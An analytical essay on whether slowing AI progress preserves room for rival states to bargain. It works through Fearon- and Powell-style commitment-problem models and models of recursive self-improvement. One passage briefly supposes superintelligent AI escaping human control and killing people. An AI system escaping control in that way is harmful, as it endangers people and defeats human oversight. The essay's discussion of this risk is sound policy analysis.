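# Does slowing AI progress preserve room to bargain, or only postpone a decisive advantage?

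## The question and the ideas it rests on

Several AI developers in the United States openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all mental work, and some developers in other countries want to do the same. A state that got such systems well before its rivals might gain a good deal of military power from them. This prospect has led some people to propose slowing AI progress. Their usual reason is that safety research takes time, as Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Another reason is diplomatic, since states whose relative power is changing have to keep revising their agreements with each other, which is easier when the change is gradual.

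Supporters of a slowdown can argue that spreading a shift in power over a longer period makes peace easier to keep, even if the shift ends up just as large. A shift in power is a change in how likely each side would be to win a conflict, and so in what each can demand. Such shifts happen all the time. A country grows richer, its neighbours concede it a little more influence each year, and nobody finds a war worth fighting. On this view, war becomes more likely when the shift is too big and too quick for concessions to keep up.

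Their opponents can accept all of this and still think a slowdown useless. They think AI systems will eventually do the research that produces better AI systems, and that progress will then speed up sharply, letting whoever reaches that point first pull away from everyone else. On this view, slowing down beforehand would not make the jump smaller or more gradual, so rivals would face the same crisis a few years later.

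So the two camps disagree less about diplomacy than about AI, though some experts question the diplomatic premise. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether slower progress is safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long, uncertain run-up to advanced AI, when states misjudge each other, and that faster, more open development could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because it pushes developers to cut corners.

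### Why rivals can usually make a deal

The diplomatic case rests on a theory of why wars happen. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys value, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. He then asks why they don't.

In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose the whole prize is worth 1, p is the chance that state A wins, and a and b are the costs of war to A and B. A will accept no share below p − a, and B will concede no share above p + b. Both sides do better with any split between those limits than by fighting, and such splits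 always exist because war always costs something.

The result assumes that there is some true chance of each side winning, that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the states can split the thing in dispute or make up for an uneven split with payments. Fearon finds none of these assumptions very demanding.

### Why the deal can fail when power is moving

If a deal nearly always exists, rational states must sometimes be unable to find or keep it. They can struggle to find one when each side has secrets about its own strength and a reason to bluff. Even a deal they find is hard to keep if one side will later be able to gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to. Political scientists call this second difficulty a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other.

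Suppose the two sides in Fearon's example divide $100 every year for ten years. A war still costs each of them $20, once, and the winner takes all the money from then on. At even odds, war in the first year is worth $480 to each side, and an even split for ten years is worth $500, so peace is better for both. But suppose everyone knows that next year A's chance of winning will jump to 90 percent and stay there. Fighting will then be worth only $70 to B over the remaining nine years, and A will have no reason to leave B more than that. A can promise more today, but no court will enforce the promise. The most A can hand over now is this year's $100. B therefore gets at most $170 by waiting and $480 by fighting now, so it fights.

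If A's chance instead climbs to the same 90 percent in nine equal yearly steps, B ends up just as weak. But B loses only a little by waiting one more year, and A can cover that loss out of the year's money: about $90 in the first year, $81 in the second, $72 in the third, and less each year after. B never has to rely on a distant promise, because it can still fight the next year if the payments stop.

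The hope that slower AI progress will keep the peace depends on this contrast. In the version with the jump, both sides still preferred some deals to war, including the even split. But the jump removed the bargaining room, which is the set of agreements that both sides prefer to conflict and would still keep later. These numbers favor the gradual case, and others would favor it less. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) examines the exact condition and traces several kinds of war back to large, rapid shifts in power.

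Fearon's own model runs over an endless series of periods, and the states value each period at a fraction δ of the one before. A's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ ever after. B attacks whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²

The right-hand side shrinks quickly as δ approaches 1, so the more the states care about the future, the smaller the jump that makes B attack. This is because B suffers the damage of war once, but would be permanently weaker if it didn't attack.

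B attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept from a stronger A, not because it expects A to attack later. A's motives may be ordinary and perfectly well known to B. Historians call an attack with this motive a preventive war. Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in exchange for being left alone, but nobody could have enforced such a promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but not that it produced the war by itself.

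A rising state can give its rivals less reason to attack by limiting or giving away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. An AI slowdown could serve the same purpose, but only if it actually limited the rising state's advantage.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the problem to AI. Suppose the United States promised never to use advanced AI against the survival of another country, and agreed to forfeit a large sum of money if it broke the promise. If AI then made the American economy many times bigger, the sum might look trivial. New leaders might also have taken over, or the old ones changed their minds. Rivals who foresee this may prefer to act early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage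 any state's bid for sole control of the most powerful AI. Patell and Guest are less pessimistic because they think real governments will be unsure whether such dominance is possible, who will get it and what the winner would want. A government with these doubts needs less reassurance than B does in the example.

### How AI could produce a jump

Most technologies spread over decades. The argument for expecting a jump from AI instead has three parts, and a person can believe one without the others.

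The first idea is a threshold effect. Past some point, a small further rise in inputs or capability produces a large change in power. Powell illustrates this with a mountain pass. Two states trade strips of land, and each strip alters the military odds slightly, until one of them contains the pass. Whoever holds the pass can suddenly defend or invade much more easily, so giving up that strip greatly changes later bargaining, even though the concession looks as small as the earlier ones.

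Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster, is the usual candidate for such a threshold in AI. A laboratory that is six months ahead of another on the same path has a modest lead while people do the research. If its AI then starts doing research ten times as fast as its staff did, the laboratory will have added five years' worth of progress at the old pace by the time the other one reaches the same stage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought which holds that once AI does most of the research, any gap can only widen, so even a small lead becomes impossible to close.

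That conclusion requires both fast research and a follower that cannot copy or steal what the leader has. Brundage, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts the second condition will hold, because the leading companies are far from able to keep a determined state out of their systems.

The last and largest step in the argument is from better AI to power over other states. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its terms on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. North Korea, for example, has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could overthrow North Korea's government without fear of losing a city. Fearon, writing in the same volume thirty years after his paper on war, thinks AI is unlikely to give anyone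 that ability. Even if he is right, a rival that wrongly expected such an advantage might still attack.

### What "slowing AI" can mean

People who argue about slowing AI often have different things in mind. At least four are worth separating:

1. The inputs to AI, such as computing power, grow more slowly.
2. The capability of AI systems grows more slowly.
3. One state's power relative to its rivals grows more slowly.
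4. The same change happens at the same speed and to the same extent, but on a later date.

The bargaining account of war is about relative power, but most practical proposals for slowing AI are about inputs such as computing power. Slowing the growth of inputs need not slow the shift in relative power. Suppose A and B each have 100 units of computing power and would double it every year, but a treaty holds both to growth of 25 percent a year. After two years each has 156 units instead of 400. But A's methods improve enough to double what it gets out of each unit every year, while B's improve by only 25 percent a year. Counting the better methods, A has the equivalent of 625 units under the treaty and B has 244. Without the treaty they would have had 1,600 and 625. A's advantage is about 2.6 to 1 in both cases.

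The example assumes that finding better methods takes little computing power. If it takes a lot, the treaty would also slow A's progress on methods and could narrow the gap. How much it takes is an empirical question.

It also matters who slows down. If B is behind and only A slows down, B catches up and, past a certain point, becomes the rising power. This is the usual objection to acting alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. But a leading state can slow down to work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This does slow the shift of power away from its rival.

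Some proposals address relative power directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses "balance of power guarantees", in which states would assure each other that their AI work will not much disturb the balance among the major powers. A weaker version would allow the balance to shift as long as no state's nuclear deterrent was endangered. Neither version requires slowing AI progress as a whole.

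### Speed limits, ceilings and pauses

Some slowdowns set a permanent ceiling on the capability developers may reach. An example is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If the ceiling is below the threshold and everyone respects it, the jump never happens. But for as long as the ceiling lasts, it does not reduce the reward for breakout, which is leaving the agreement, openly or in secret, to reach a decisive capability before others can respond. States would have to believe that others would detect and punish a violation, and *The Closing Window* (2026) allows that punishment might mean military force in extreme cases.

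A temporary pause has a different weakness. If developers stop training new systems for two years while factories keep making chips, they will have two years' worth of extra chips when they resume. Such unused potential is called an overhang, and it could make the jump in capabilities after the pause steeper than it would have been without one.

A limit on the rate of progress lets capability keep rising, but more slowly, and its effect depends on whether it still applies once AI takes over the research. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two laboratories six months apart, a limit halves the speed of everything, including the research that AI does. The follower would then need a year to reach the stage where AI takes over, and the leader's AI would work at five times the old human pace instead of ten. The leader would still gain five years' worth of progress during that year. This proportional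 slowdown leaves the gap as large as before, but the gap takes twice as long to open, so rivals have twice as long to respond. They would not get that extra time from a limit that slowed only human researchers and stopped working once AI took over.

Such a slowdown would only move the date, and the ten-year example shows how little that can be worth. If A's jump from 50 to 90 percent comes in the fifth year instead of the second, B accepts an even split for three years and then fights in the fourth, when it can get $330 by fighting and at most $140 by waiting. The extra years could still have been useful if the two states had spent them building some way to enforce a promise, but the delay alone would not have done that. Slower progress before the decisive step is therefore not enough evidence in favour of a slowdown. We also need to know whether the slowdown changes the size or speed of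 that step, or only its date.

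## Bargaining models: when a slower power shift still leads to war

Two states can face a shift in power that proceeds in small, equal, predictable steps for ten years and still have no deal that both would keep. Political scientists have worked out how sudden a shift must be to prevent such a deal, and their results are less encouraging for supporters of a slowdown than the examples above, which make sudden shifts look dangerous and gradual ones look safe.

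### How large a shift in one year is too large

States A and B again divide $100 every year, but this time there is no final year, and each state values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's. A is the rising state, and pₜ is its chance of winning a war that starts in year t. The winner takes all the money from then on, but the war permanently destroys a share d of it.

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, gave a general condition under which peace is impossible in situations like this one, and Powell applied it to several kinds of war two years later. Let W be today's value of the whole endless stream of money. The derivation then has four steps:

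1. If B fights in year t, it can expect (1 − pₜ)(1 − d)W.
2. If B waits, A can hand over this year's $100 and no more, since that is all there is.
3. From next year on, A will accept nothing worse than what it could then get by fighting, which is pₜ₊₁(1 − d)W. A would break any promise to live on less.
4. So the most B can get by waiting is the whole stream minus today's value of A's minimum, or W − δpₜ₊₁(1 − d)W.

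B fights if fighting is worth more than the most it can get by waiting:

(1 − pₜ)(1 − d)W + δpₜ₊₁(1 − d)W > W

In words, war follows if what B could win by fighting now, plus today's value of what A could win by fighting next year, comes to more than everything there is to divide. Dividing both sides by (1 − d)W and rearranging gives a handier version:

δpₜ₊₁ − pₜ > d/(1 − d)

The left side measures how much stronger A is about to become. The right side is a threshold that depends only on how destructive war is. If A's strength never changes, the left side is negative and the condition never holds.

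Suppose, for illustration, that war destroys a fifth of what the states are fighting over (d = 0.2) and that δ is 0.95. The whole stream is then worth $2,000 and the threshold is 0.25. If A's chance of winning will jump from 0.2 this year to 0.9 next year, the left side is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.655, which exceeds the threshold, so B attacks. B expects $1,280 from fighting but would get at most $632 by waiting, even if A made the largest concessions it could credibly offer.

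An uncertain jump can also meet the threshold, because Powell's general version uses A's expected strength next year, which weights the jump by its probability. In the illustration, a 40 percent chance that the jump comes next year gives a figure of 0.256, just over the threshold, while a 30 percent chance gives 0.19, which is below it.

Powell's condition applies to much more than war between states, because B can secure its payoff through any inefficient use of power. The same inequality explains why a rich elite launches a coup during an economic crisis, when it is briefly strong, and why rebels fight on while a government is briefly weak. Powell says the direct evidence for the mechanism is strongest in two-party legislatures, where power changes hands overnight. He doubts that differences in economic growth have shifted military power fast enough to cause wars this way, but says realistic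 numbers for such simple models are very hard to find.

### Slow shifts that still end in war

If A's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.9 over ten years, by 0.07 a year, the figure for the first year is 0.95 × 0.27 − 0.2, or about 0.06, and it is lower in every later year. These values are all far below 0.25, so peace looks possible on Powell's test.

But the test looks only one year ahead. By its estimate, B can get at most about $1,590 by waiting, and nearly all of that is money A would have to leave to B after the first year. A might agree to leave that much when it has a 27 percent chance of winning a war, but it would not agree nine years later, when its chance is 90 percent.

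Krainin (2015), in the journal *Political Science Research and Methods*, replaced next year with the worst future year. The reasoning is otherwise the same. Suppose A hands B every dollar for k years. In year t + k, A will still insist on what it could get by fighting then, so B can get no more than W − δᵏpₜ₊ₖ(1 − d)W in total. Peace is therefore impossible if, for any number of years k,

δᵏpₜ₊ₖ − pₜ > d/(1 − d)

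When k is 1, this is Powell's condition. In the ten-year illustration, the worst year is the tenth, when the figure is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.9 − 0.2, or about 0.34. Even if B collected the full $100 every year for ten years, and then everything A could credibly leave it, the total would be worth only $1,138 today. Fighting is worth $1,280, so B attacks in the first year, even though A is about to become only slightly stronger.

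The table gives both figures for a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 in equal yearly steps. A figure above 0.25 means war.

| Years the rise takes | Looking one year ahead | Looking to the worst year ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.655 | War |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.61 | War |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | War |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.34 | War |
| 13 | 0.04 | 0.26 | War |
| 14 | 0.04 | 0.24 | Peace possible |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.14 | Peace possible |

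So the slowdown camp is right that spreading out a power shift can prevent war, but the shift may have to be very slow. With these numbers, proportionally stretching a ten-year rise to fourteen years would be enough, but a one-year rise would have to take fourteen times as long.

Extra time helps here only because states care less about distant losses than near ones. If both states were more impatient, with δ at 0.90, a rise over seven years would be slow enough, but with δ at 0.99 it would have to take 69 years. As δ approaches 1, the condition depends only on the size of the rise, not on how long it takes. Governments that plan for the very long term would therefore gain little from a slower shift of the same size.

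In the earlier ten-year example, A kept the peace by making up for B's decline year by year. This worked because the money ran out after ten years, so one year's $100 was at least a tenth of everything still at stake, which was enough to cover a year's decline. Here one year's money is only a twentieth of everything still at stake, and B loses more than that by waiting.

Both conditions also make peace easier to reach, because they assume that B gets everything A could credibly give up. A rising state may concede less. Suppose that each year A leaves B only as much as B could get by fighting. Then even in the twenty-year case, B expects $1,280 from fighting in the first year and at most $1,263 from waiting, so it fights. The rise would have to take thirty years for B to accept such terms. "Peace possible" in the table therefore means only that some workable deal exists, not that the two states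 will reach it.

Krainin's result brings the bargaining models closer to the older power transition theory, which traces great wars to a challenger slowly overtaking the leading state. It also implies that even if AI changes the balance of power over a decade rather than a year, rivals may still be unable to bargain their way through the change.

A long contest can also lead to war without any shift in power. The models above treat weapons as free. When Powell adds the cost of arming, a state that can safely deter its rival may still prefer to fight if it would otherwise have to pay for deterrence forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he feared that the endless expense would push the country into war or dictatorship. A slowdown that kept rivals armed and watchful for longer would add to this cost.

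### Putting off a jump

Opponents of a slowdown expect a jump at a threshold instead. In the earlier ten-year example, delaying a jump only delayed the war, and the same is true when the money never runs out.

Suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.2 for N years and then jumps to 0.9. On the eve of the jump the figure is 0.655, whether N is two or fifty. Until then the two states can keep the peace, because B needs $64 of a year's money to put off war for that year and A needs $16, and the $100 covers both. In the last year before the jump, the $100 is no longer enough, and B attacks. This agrees with another of Krainin's conclusions, that a power shift may cause war only after some delay.

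The extra years of peace are worth having, because a war that destroys $400 of value ten years from now costs $239 in today's terms. But a government can't tell from the calm first years of a slowdown how it will end.

Either of two other changes would prevent the war without changing the date of the power shift. If something capped A's final chance of winning at 0.45, the figure would be 0.95 × 0.45 − 0.2, or about 0.23, and some deal would hold even if the shift still came in a single year. If war destroyed 40 percent of the stakes instead of 20 percent, the bar would rise to 0.667, just above 0.655.

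A small jump in power therefore does not lead to war. Powell's example of the mountain pass illustrates a 1996 model of Fearon's, in which two states bargain over land. They never fight if a small concession always produces a small change in power, but they may fight if power jumps at some point. Powell reworked the model so that war destroys a fixed share d of the value, as in the illustration, and found that the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. If d is 0.2, that is a jump of 25 percentage points. So the case against a slowdown depends on AI producing a large jump in relative military power, not just in what AI systems can do.

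In this model, nuclear deterrence keeps the peace only while both sides expect it to last. If a war between nuclear states would destroy half of everything at stake, whether fought before or after the shift, the bar is 1, and no shift in power can reach it. But a decisive strategic advantage is partly a lead that lets its holder fight a war with little damage to itself. Suppose war would destroy half of the $2,000 today but none of it once A has jumped to a 90 percent chance of winning. B then expects $800 from fighting now and at most $290 from waiting, so it fights.

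A slowdown would also do little about the advantage of striking first. Suppose each side is more likely to win if it attacks first. A state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to do so, which immediately shifts some power to the rival. Powell shows that for patient states this has the same effect as any other sudden shift in power. If war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, peace breaks down once striking first, rather than being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, even if neither state is growing stronger.

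### Bargaining over power itself

All these models take A's rise as given, and the two states bargain only over money or land. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, thinks this is unrealistic because states also bargain over weapons, troops and bases, which matter mainly because they decide who would win a war. He asks why A doesn't offer to give up some of its future strength if that is what frightens B.

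Chadefaux's model has two periods. In each, a state proposes a division of both territory and military resources, and the resources determine each side's chance of winning in the next period. Chadefaux proves that under these conditions the two states never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. The rising state no longer has to promise to behave well once it is strong. The agreement is credible because that state accepts less strength now and so will be weaker later.

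The capped case in the illustration shows why A might agree to limit its own strength. If A heads for a 90 percent chance of winning, B attacks at once, and A can expect only $320 from the war. If A limits itself to 45 percent, it can count on at least $684, because it could get that much by fighting next year. B can then get up to $1,316, compared with $1,280 from attacking. Both are better off with the limit, and A gains much more than B.

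This is the strongest theoretical argument for negotiated limits on AI, but it supports limiting relative power, which slower progress may not do. Chadefaux also describes several conditions under which the bargain fails.

Knowledge, training and morale are hard for a state to give up, and so are better methods of building AI. Chadefaux argues that such strengths mostly multiply the value of material resources, so a state can offset them by giving up more of those resources. In one version he suggests, power is the product of material and immaterial strength, each raised to some exponent. If the exponents are equal, a state whose methods become four times as good has to cut its material resources to a quarter to keep its power unchanged. A limit on computing power could do this in principle, but states would have to know how much the methods had improved and keep tightening the limit to match.

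Some capabilities cannot be gained or given up in small steps. A country's first nuclear weapon, for example, changes its position far more than its twentieth. A state bargaining over such a capability may have to choose between giving up too little to reassure its rival and giving up so much that it endangers itself. If the decisive step in AI is also all or nothing, the two states may have no intermediate level of capability to agree on.

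People may also want the sources of power for their own sake. Chadefaux gives the example of economic growth, which China might refuse to reduce merely to reassure its neighbours. Cannons are easier to give up because they don't improve living standards. AI looks more like growth, because the same chips and systems can serve hospitals, factories and armies.

When benefits and power overlap like this, each side's patience matters. A rising state will concede a lot today only if it is patient enough to wait until it can win much of it back. Chadefaux suggests that autocrats may be more patient than elected leaders, so the most dangerous pair would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. He adds that a government's patience is hard to observe, which makes the idea hard to test.

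Domestic politics can also make a deal harder to reach or keep. Voters or generals may value weapons for the prestige they bring, and a government that agrees to a long schedule of reductions cannot bind the next one to carry it out.

### Arming in secret

A state can only bargain over a rise that its rival knows about. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a commentary on the political science blog Political Violence at a Glance, contrasts economic growth with a decision to arm. Japan and West Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s, but they chose not to build powerful militaries or nuclear weapons, and the United States never saw them as threats. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but building nuclear weapons would have protected it from an American invasion. On this view, the sharpest shifts in power come from what governments decide to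 build, and governments can try to hide those decisions.

*Known Unknowns* (Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, 2014) models a state deciding whether to invest in weapons that will make it much stronger in the next period. Its rival receives an imperfect signal of this choice and decides whether to attack before the weapons are ready. If the rival could see the investment clearly, there would be no war, because the state would expect an attack and would not invest. If the signal is poor, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only when it is too late to stop. The rival knows this, so it sometimes attacks without good evidence, and the state it attacks may not have been arming.

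In the earlier example, B might attack on weak evidence that A is arming. Suppose that in ordinary times B gets the best terms A would accept, worth $1,680, and that A could secretly prepare to raise its chance of winning a war from 0.2 to 0.9. If A is doing so, waiting is worth only $616 to B. Attacking is worth $1,280 either way, since the new weapons are not ready yet. B then prefers to attack once it thinks there is a 38 percent chance that A is arming, even though it still thinks A is probably innocent. If war destroyed 10 percent of the value instead of 20, a 17 percent chance would be enough. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in general terms: the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely states are to launch one against a rival that isn't arming.

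Better information changes this a good deal. Suppose B initially saw a 54 percent chance of a secret programme. If an inspection that catches half of all such programmes and never raises a false alarm found nothing, B's estimate would fall just below the point at which it attacks. A slower programme would also be easier to catch. If the preparations took three years instead of one, and each yearly inspection had an independent 50 percent chance of finding them, B would discover seven out of eight programmes before the jump. A slowdown could help in this way without making the final shift smaller, but only if it also slowed secret work and B could still stop what it found.

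Patell and Guest use the same sort of threshold when they recommend that the United States find ways to show restraint. Such measures only have to keep a rival's concern below the level at which it would attack. They think this might be possible even if the rival has no doubts about America's coming dominance or America's intentions, but it would take a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs.

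However, learning more about a rival can make a state more willing to fight. In Powell's account of the late 1930s, Britain first made concessions because it was unsure what Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. If a slowdown gives states more time to study each other, it will reassure some and convince others that they have to fight.

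### More players, mistakes and shared danger

Most of these models assume two states, each acting as a single decision-maker with accurate expectations about the future. Real contests over AI meet none of these assumptions, and relaxing them does not always change the models' conclusions in the same direction.

A third state makes limits harder to agree on. Chadefaux sketches a case in which a rising state could reassure one neighbour by giving up some of its strength, but would then be weaker against another. If the second relationship matters enough, the rising state prefers to fight the first neighbour. He leaves out alliances to keep the mathematics manageable, so the sketch shows only that adding a third state can make a workable two-state bargain fail. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI could face this problem if other countries did not join it.

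Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose war even when a settlement would be better for the country as a whole, if winning the war would improve the faction's chances of staying in power. Slower AI progress would not remove that motive.

Mistakes can prevent wars as well as cause them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. In the models' terms, B would not attack because it would not expect the jump. This protection depends on disbelief, so it would weaken as AI systems became more capable. A slowdown might preserve it for longer, or might give sceptical leaders time to change their minds.

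The models also leave out any danger from the technology itself, whose only effect is to shift power from B to A. If superintelligent AI could escape control and kill people in both countries, each state might prefer that neither build it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes this as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. This is much easier to solve than a commitment problem, because a believable promise to cooperate as long as the other side does would be enough. For similar reasons, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

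How far this helps depends on how large A thinks the danger is. In the illustration, A can expect at least $1,440 once it has made the jump, while the best terms B could offer if A never makes it are worth $720. A would therefore give up the attempt for its own sake only if it believed the jump was more likely than not to ruin both countries. A smaller danger would still give B slightly more reason to attack, since a 10 percent chance of ruin lowers the most B can get by waiting from $632 to $579. The danger would bring the two sides closer to a deal only if A's leaders shared B's fear.

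## Models and measurements of self-improving AI

The bargaining models take A's rise as given. For AI, how far and how fast one side rises may depend on what happens once AI systems do most of the research that improves them. People argued about this for half a century with almost no data, and most of the data that now exist come from a single company.

### The argument over a threshold

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the passage and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, with the now usual name for the idea, "recursive self-improvement".

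Yudkowsky later compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. As long as each splitting atom set off fewer than one other on average, the reaction died away. A few more layers took the average slightly above one, and the reaction grew by itself. If AI works like this, years of modest progress are weak evidence of what will happen after it crosses the threshold.

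In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the speed of progress as the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, each improvement adds to that effort, and progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as fast. Bostrom argued that the faster this happens, the more likely one project is to finish before its nearest rival has begun.

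Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at AI research before anyone builds an excellent one, and that companies will use the mediocre one because it is useful. AI progress should therefore speed up gradually. He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years is still very fast, at about 19 percent growth a year.

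Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. If progress comes in steps instead, rivals get some warning, and a slowdown can affect the process after it has begun.

### What makes growth explosive

Economists have reduced much of this argument to a question about one number. They start from an equation that Charles Jones devised in 1995 for the growth of ideas, which Ord writes as

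dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the state of the technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, because people find the easy ideas first.

To apply this to AI, let A be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a system gets out of a given amount of computing. Once AI does all the research, the workforce is the amount of computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A. Putting L = CA into the equation gives

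dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is above 1, and efficiency grows by a larger percentage each year than the year before. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the research workforce doubles. Since the workforce is now AI, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. The larger workforce then makes possible another 1.5 doublings of efficiency if r is 1.5, so progress accelerates, but only 0.8 of a doubling if r is 0.8, so progress slows.

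The threshold argument needs r to be above 1, and the best estimates put it there. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as its default, but it allows a roughly tenfold range for the parameter that stands for β, wide enough to put r well below 1 or far above it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but recommends preparing for explosive growth. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave explosive growth a 20 percent chance within two years of AI reaching human level.

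Even if r is above 1, how far above matters a great deal. The table is based on four assumptions: AI does all the research, the supply of chips is fixed, researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time until doublings come ten times as fast | Efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | Never | – |
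| 1.0 | As long as the last | Never | – |
| 1.2 | 11% less time than the last | 4.1 years | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 21% less | 2.2 years | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 28% less | 1.6 years | 130-fold |

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in the estimated range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The bottom row comes close to that. If r is 1.2, which is also within the range, the same acceleration would take four years and require a millionfold gain in efficiency, and software may well hit some limit before then. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who co-wrote the paper with Chan, had already examined with Daniel Eth in 2025 whether software alone could produce an explosion. Ord notes that Davidson and Eth did not expect the improvements to continue forever either.

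### Computing power as a bottleneck

A software explosion could also stall for lack of chips, which researchers need to run experiments and which better software cannot supply. Chan and colleagues say the limited data available would rule out a software explosion if those experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in large systems, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from some very small ones and may get better at it.

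Other bottlenecks are possible. The supply of internet text will soon grow too slowly to support even the current pace, so developers increasingly have models learn from their own attempts at tasks with checkable answers. This works for mathematics and programming, but it is less clear that it works for biology. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues found little evidence on which tasks those would be or how much they would slow the rest.

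Chips matter most for a slowdown because governments can limit them. Suppose the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of each of its two inputs, labour and experiments. While people do the research, halving the chips for experiments slows progress by only 29 percent, and AI tools that double researchers' productivity would cancel the effect. Once AI does all the research, chips supply the labour as well, so halving them halves the pace at any given level of efficiency.

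A limit on chips could therefore slow progress more after AI takes over the research than before. It would lower C in the equation above without changing the exponent on A, so an explosive process would be slower but still explosive. The opponents' claim that a slowdown changes only the date is right if the limit ends at the threshold or AI researchers can evade it by using hidden chips, but it is too strong if the limit lasts.

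### Slowing a runaway process

Suppose, for example, that capability A starts at 1 and grows at the rate s × A², with s = 0.1 a year. After t years, A = 1/(1 − st), so capability reaches 2 in year 5 and 4 in year 7.5, and it would pass every finite level by year 10.

| Slowdown | A reaches 8 | A reaches 16 | The step takes | Growth runs away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 8.75 | Year 9.375 | 0.625 years | Year 10 |
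| s halved throughout | Year 17.5 | Year 18.75 | 1.25 years | Year 20 |
| s halved until A reaches 8 | Year 17.5 | Year 18.125 | 0.625 years | Year 18.75 |

Both slowdowns delay the dangerous step by almost nine years, but only the proportional one gives rivals longer to respond to the step itself. It doubles their time from seven and a half months to fifteen, which is still far less than the fourteenfold increase needed for a one-year rise in power in the earlier bargaining illustration.

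The example exaggerates how explosive AI progress is likely to be. In Jones's equation, λ is at most 1 and β is above 0, so the exponent on A stays below 2. Real capability also will not become infinite. Ord points out that such a model can fit much of the rise and still fail near the end.

Ord also describes a limit that smooth growth curves leave out. People or AIs must design, train and deploy each new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, capability may still grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

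Suppose in the example that a new model appears once a year and adds 0.1 × A² to the capability of the last one. Capability is then only about 6 in year 10, when the smooth curve has already grown without bound. It passes 16 in year 12 and 16,000 in year 15. Yearly releases therefore delay the fastest growth by a few years, but they make progress lumpier. The model of year 13 is three times as capable as the one before it, and the next is almost seven times as capable as that. To a rival, a release like that could look very much like the jump in the bargaining models.

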